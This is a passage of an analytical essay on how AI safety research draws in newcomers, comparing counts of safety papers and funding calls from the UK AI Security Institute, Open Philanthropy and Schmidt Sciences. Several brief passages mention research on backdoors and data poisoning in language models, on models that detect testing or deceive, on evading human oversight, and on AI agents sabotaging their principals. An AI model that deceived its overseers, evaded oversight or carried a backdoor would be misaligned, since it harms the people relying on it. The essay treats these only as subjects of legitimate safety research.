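Chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% in networks with randomly shuffled labels. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so part of the distance between the groups comes from ethics researchers having few co-author links with one another.

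The bigger problem for recruitment is that Roytburg and Miller excluded everyone with only one paper in their collection, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. They removed 16,126 of 20,690 authors (78%) this way, and warn that the results may not represent newcomers. An ethics researcher whose only paper in the collection was a first safety paper from 2024 would be missing. Looking up what those 16,126 people had worked on before would be more useful.

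The keywords are some evidence of the 2016 list's influence. Roytburg and Miller drew their safety terms, including "reward hacking", "scalable oversight" and "distributional shift", from surveys that consider the list's five problems. The list evidently helped to define what counts as safety research, but this also creates a bias, because researchers who study similar failures in different words are less likely to be counted as working on safety.

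Differences in method may help keep safety and ethics researchers apart. In Silva's count, 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers. An academic who studies discrimination through interviews or audits of real systems would find few safety papers to use as a model. The 2024 agenda invites such researchers to contribute, but they might still struggle to publish their results as safety research.

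### A broader definition of safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, estimates in *Still a drop in the bucket* that researchers published about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The 2026 conference count, by contrast, found only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023.

Part of the difference arises because ETO searched a vast collection of articles, while the other team searched only three conferences. The rest comes from ETO's broader definition, which covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness to noisy data, unwanted bias and explanations of a model's decisions, most of which the 2026 count puts under reliability or ethics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also used a broad definition, and the largest group of papers in their review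 was about noise and unusual data.

The choice of comparison papers also matters. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered only generative AI research from five companies and six leading American universities, including research on how systems perform after release.

| Count | Period | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three conferences | 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% of accepted papers |
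| Silva | 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% of accepted papers |
| ETO | 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% of AI research |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% of generative AI papers |

Under the broader definition, growth looks slower and more international. ETO estimates that the number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. In its more recent data, the number grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India from 2019 to 2024. Carnegie Mellon University published the most safety articles in that period (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588).

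This definition also makes it much harder to say who is an outsider. A statistician who has worked on noisy data since 2010 is an established safety researcher under ETO's definition, but would be a newcomer under the 2026 count's definition if they began studying how language models deceive people. The narrower definition is better for studying recruitment to the problems in the recent papers because it reflects that change of subject. ETO does not count research agendas as safety research, so its definition would normally exclude the 2024 agenda itself.

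## What happens when a problem list comes with funding

Most researchers who publish conference papers leave no record of why they took up safety research. We know a little more about grant applicants, because they respond to a particular list of problems by a known date. In a call for proposals, a funder publishes a list of research problems and invites applications for grants to work on them. The list often comes with the kind of background found in an open-problem paper, and researchers look for a problem that suits their skills. Successful applicants may get from the funder the time, computing power and advice that readers of an open-problem paper have to find for themselves.

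### Problems sorted by discipline

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million for research on aligning and controlling AI systems. Its backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. Institute staff wrote in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that they had deliberately focused on areas the safety community underrates. Krueger and Anwar had much the same aim for their 2024 agenda but had no money to offer.

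The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda has 11 areas. Some are academic subjects, such as cryptography, computational complexity, economics and cognitive science, while others, such as interpretability, are branches of AI research. The institute's *Our priority research areas* advises readers to go straight to their own subject. Entries explain a problem, say why it matters and suggest subproblems. The *Interpretability* page also separates established subproblems from questions on which staff know of no earlier work, which helps newcomers avoid repeating what has been done.

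The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* shows how such a list can save an outsider time. One of its problems starts from a 2015 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who doesn't know everything an employee could do. Suppose the employer knows of one way of working, which produces goods worth 100 on average and costs the employee 16 in effort. The employer offers a share α of the output. The employee can gain 100α − 16 by working in the known way, and will choose another way only if it is at least as rewarding. Effort never costs less than zero, so the average output y must satisfy

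αy ≥ 100α − 16

The employer keeps the rest of the output, which is worth at least

(1 − α)(100 − 16/α)

This guarantee is highest when α is 0.4. The employee then produces at least 60 on average and the employer keeps at least 36, whatever other options the employee turns out to have. Carroll showed that no other kind of contract guarantees more.

The theorem assumes that the unknown options include nothing that would severely harm the employer, such as sabotage. That is a poor assumption for an AI agent with abilities nobody anticipated. The institute therefore asks what arrangement is best when reducing the chance of harm also makes the system less useful. An economist who knows Carroll's work could start on this question without first studying how language models work.

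### From 800 applications to 60 projects

In its notice for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, the government welcomed people just beginning to explore the subject and said progress would need researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". Applications were open for only six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September. Applicants could adapt an existing idea to a new problem in that time, but they could hardly learn a new field.

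According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, applicants first submitted an expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a "research sponsor", and a panel without the sponsors assessed the proposals. Successful projects could receive cash, computing credits and expert advice. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, which a university can manage more easily than an independent researcher with no savings.

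The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applications. The funded projects came from only eight countries, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

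There are far fewer than 466 dedicated safety organisations, so most of these institutions must have been universities, companies and other bodies with wider interests. This doesn't show that the applicants were new to the subject, because a safety researcher at an ordinary university would also add to the count. The same caveat applies to the conference papers that had no visible tie to the safety field.

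By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, or an average of about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so roughly 27 may have depended on the later money. OpenAI said that its contribution did not affect how projects were selected and only increased the number of vetted projects that could receive grants. The list of problems was the same for all 60. The applicants had already applied, so the extra money could not have attracted them, but it probably decided whether many of them got a grant.

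The average grant is about $600,000, close to the estimated $650,000 cost of training the nine largest models in the 2025 poisoning study. Funding on this scale would let academics attempt experiments described in the 2024 agenda that they could not afford before.

### Were the winners outsiders?

The table lists earlier connections to the safety field for some of the winners whose projects the institute or their employers have described. An outside academic would not have such connections.

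| Grant winners | Subject | Earlier connection |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) | Economics | The institute's agenda cites their work |
| Eva Silverstein (Stanford) | Physics | Her partner on the project, Ganguli, had a safety grant |
| Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Theory of neural networks | An Open Philanthropy grant for interpretability |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping (ELLIS Institute Tübingen) | Machine learning | Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko had published on safety |
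| LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio | Safer design of AI systems | Bengio is on the Alignment Project's advisory board |

Bergemann and Morris are the best candidates for newcomers to safety research, since the announcement mentions no earlier safety work by either of them. They are known for mechanism design, which studies how to set rules so that self-interested people produce a good result, and for information design, which studies what information to give those people. Their project examines how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. It also covers "memory design", because a developer can make an AI system forget something on purpose, which an employer can't do with an employee.

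However, the agenda had already cited Bergemann and Morris's 2005 paper on robust mechanism design and their 2019 paper on information design. They would not have needed to search the list for a problem that suited their skills, because the institute had built two of its problems around their research. This is a sensible way to recruit experts, and an open-problem paper could do the same. But the institute has not said whether they found the call themselves or were invited, so it is hard to know how much the published list contributed.

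Silverstein and Ganguli are testing Energy Conserving Descent, a training method that Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. Ordinary training is a bit like letting a ball roll downhill until friction stops it in one of many valleys, and it is hard to predict which one. The new method is more like a ball rolling without friction, whose energy stays constant. Its movements follow a known probability distribution, so researchers may be able to predict what kind of model training will produce, and perhaps steer training away from misaligned models.

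The UK AI Security Institute's agenda has no heading for physics. The closest match is probably its *Learning Theory* page, which is about how training affects a model's behaviour in new situations. Silverstein may be an outside academic, but Ganguli is not, since Open Philanthropy had funded him under an earlier call. He also directs a research collaboration on the physics of learning, and she is a member. She could have come to the Alignment Project through him, without looking through a list of problems.

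Other winners had already worked on the problem that the institute paid them to study. The ELLIS Institute (2026) says its team will investigate whether models can detect that someone is testing them, and the agenda's entry on that problem cites Abdelnabi's 2025 work. But the grant supports five full-time researchers for two years, and some of them may be newcomers whom a count of outsiders among project leaders would miss.

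*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, describes two more projects. In one, Ben Van Roy will develop a mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. In the other, John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Van Roy will study what data an AI agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. The first is clearly a safety problem, but a statistician could have worked on the second without thinking of it as safety research. Finding out how many winners changed subject would require comparing all 60 projects with their leaders' earlier publications.

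In February 2026 the UK government said a second funding round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute later said on its page for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had started preparing a proposal could still work on the agenda's problems, but they would need other funding.

### Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas

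Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a bigger call in early 2025. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months. That was about twice the Alignment Project's original £15 million, or $20 million according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Grants would usually range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from access to commercial models to a new professor's laboratory.

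The first step was a 300-word expression of interest, which the funder aimed to answer within two weeks. The funder encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics. Keeping this step short also made sense given its limited staff time. Before the call, Peter Favaloro, who made grants in this area, had written that the funder's technical safety work was limited too much by how many grants its staff could handle.

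The call covered 21 research areas, and a longer guide offered about 100 example projects. Max Nadeau, a co-author of the 2023 paper on RLHF, helped write the guide. On the AI Alignment Forum, Open Philanthropy described it as a resource for technical people getting started in alignment research. Newcomers could therefore use it as an open-problem paper without applying for funding.

Open Philanthropy's list is more useful to newcomers than the 2024 agenda in one respect, because it shows which areas the funder prefers, while the agenda doesn't rank its questions. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourite areas, including tests of whether misaligned models could get round human oversight. It marked three others with a dagger because funding for them would be harder to get, and advised anyone considering several areas to avoid these. The funder admitted that the list was biased towards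 areas its staff knew well, so the stars are a better guide to what it would fund than to what matters most.

Some of the example projects would suit a beginner. One is to check an earlier finding that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, can fail to remove a backdoor and sometimes makes it worse. The student would repeat the experiment and then test whether small changes affected the result. The question, method and expected result are clear from the start.

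The guide's eligibility criteria are much narrower than the questions in an open-problem paper. For research on backdoors, Open Philanthropy (2025) required applicants to assume that the attacker had full access to the model's parameters. It also preferred backdoors that caused competent, harmful behaviour to ones that merely made the output useless. In the 2025 poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, the attacker could only add documents to the training data, and the main backdoor produced gibberish. Open Philanthropy would probably have rejected a student's proposal for that study under this heading.

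Open Philanthropy called the exercise "partly an experiment" to learn how much demand there was for safety funding. It does not seem to have published how many people applied, how many were new to safety or how much of the $40 million it spent. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a member of the team disputes that grantmakers mainly sort through proposals and decide on the borderline ones. If staff also help to create the best projects, the number of applications would be an incomplete measure of the results.

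The outcome of the earlier call that funded Ganguli is better documented. Open Philanthropy recommended about $15.7 million for projects on alignment and deep learning, and named 23 recipients, nearly all at universities. They included David Krueger, last author of the 2024 agenda, as well as He He and Samuel Bowman, who both later worked on Wen's study. He He's grant, for research on truthful and honest AI, is another possible reason for her work on safety, besides her contribution to the agenda and her connection with Bowman.

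### A narrower list from Schmidt Sciences

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, which had paid for the 2025 interpretability review by Sharkey and colleagues, invited proposals for a pilot programme in interpretability, with a deadline of 26 May. Each project could receive between $300,000 and $1 million over one to three years. The review covers the whole field, but Schmidt Sciences would pay only for research on deceptive behaviour in language models. It wanted methods that could detect when what a model says or does contradicts what it internally represents as true or best, and methods that could then make the model more truthful.

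| Subject in the review | Treatment in the 2026 call |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and auditing | Kept for detecting deception, but not for auditing in general |
| Editing and control | Kept for making models more truthful |
| Fair comparison with simpler methods | Kept and made a central test, since tools should beat methods that don't need access to a model's parameters |
| Better sparse autoencoders | Dropped unless researchers test whether they improve monitoring or steering |
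| Predicting how models behave in new situations | Dropped unless researchers also study deception |
| Scientific discovery | Dropped unless researchers also study deception |
| Effects on society | Dropped unless researchers analyse the model's reasoning |

Most of the exclusions are conditional. A researcher with a new kind of autoencoder, for example, could still apply after adding a test on deceptive models. The funder also planned to support some related topics through a separate call on trustworthy AI, so the table doesn't show everything the funder was willing to support. Still, a biologist drawn to the review's section on scientific discovery would find little to apply for in this call.

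The narrower list gives a newcomer one practical goal and a clear test of success, both of which are hard to find in the review. It also comes with computing power, help from software engineers and access to commercial models. Universities may like it less because the funder caps overheads at 10% of the budget, and many of them normally charge much more.

The only recorded connection between the call and the review is that Schmidt Sciences funded the review and gave feedback on it. The text of the call does not name the review or describe it as an influence on the choice of topics. The version posted on LessWrong has seven numbered citations but no reference list, so one of them could be to the review, but this is less likely because they mostly support claims about particular experiments on deception and steering.

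The narrower focus has other plausible explanations. Google DeepMind's team had already recommended starting from practical safety goals. The UK AI Security Institute had put lie detection first on its interpretability page, which doesn't mention the review either. Schmidt Sciences was one of the Alignment Project's backers, so it would have known about that agenda. All three organisations could have reached similar conclusions from the same disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

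### Lists with and without money

The 800 applications to the Alignment Project are the largest recorded response to any of these lists. But an application shows only that someone would like funding to work on a problem, and a short expression of interest takes little effort to write. Some applicants may have already been planning the same project or added a sentence about alignment to a proposal they had sent elsewhere.

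Money can also change a researcher's subject without any published list. Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $500,000 over four years for teaching, course development and research by two graduate students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen. Its stated purpose was to help them explore moving from optimisation algorithms to AI alignment. The grant resembles recruitment more closely than most of the evidence about lists does, because the funder named the students, their old subject and the intended new one. However, the grant record does not show whether they stayed in alignment or what had interested them in it.

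A problem list probably helps applicants in a way that money alone does not. An economist who hears that a government wants alignment research may have no idea what to propose, and a page about Carroll's theorem provides a starting point. The list also helps the funder by attracting more proposals on the subjects the funder cares about. But neither the Alignment Project nor the two other calls can show how much the list adds, because every applicant saw the problems and the offer of money together.

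Funders could ask applicants what they would do without a grant. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes a separate programme, the Challenge Fund, which had grants of up to £200,000 and required applicants to propose research that would not happen otherwise. Applicants have a reason to say their research depends on the grant, so their answers are weak evidence.

The 41 projects that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund would make a better test. Their leaders had read the same list, written full proposals and been offered the same help from a sponsor. Suppose two years later 50 of the 60 funded teams (83%) were working on their proposed problem, compared with 20 of the 41 unfunded teams (49%). The money would explain at most about 34 percentage points, and probably less, because the panel presumably chose the stronger teams. The 20 unfunded teams would show that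 many people persist without a grant from this programme, though some might have found money elsewhere.

A funder could test the effect of the list separately from the effect of the money by offering the same amount to two randomly chosen groups of university departments and sending only one group a list of problems in their discipline. It could then compare how many people from each group applied, how many of those applicants had never worked on safety, and how good their proposals were.

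Neither test would show whether newcomers stay after the money runs out, and most of the Alignment Project's grants are too recent to tell. The 23 people named under Open Philanthropy's earlier call would be a better group to study, since they had their grants by March 2024. Anyone could look up what they have published since and whether they still work on the funded problems. Several had already worked on related subjects, so those who had not would be the most informative cases.
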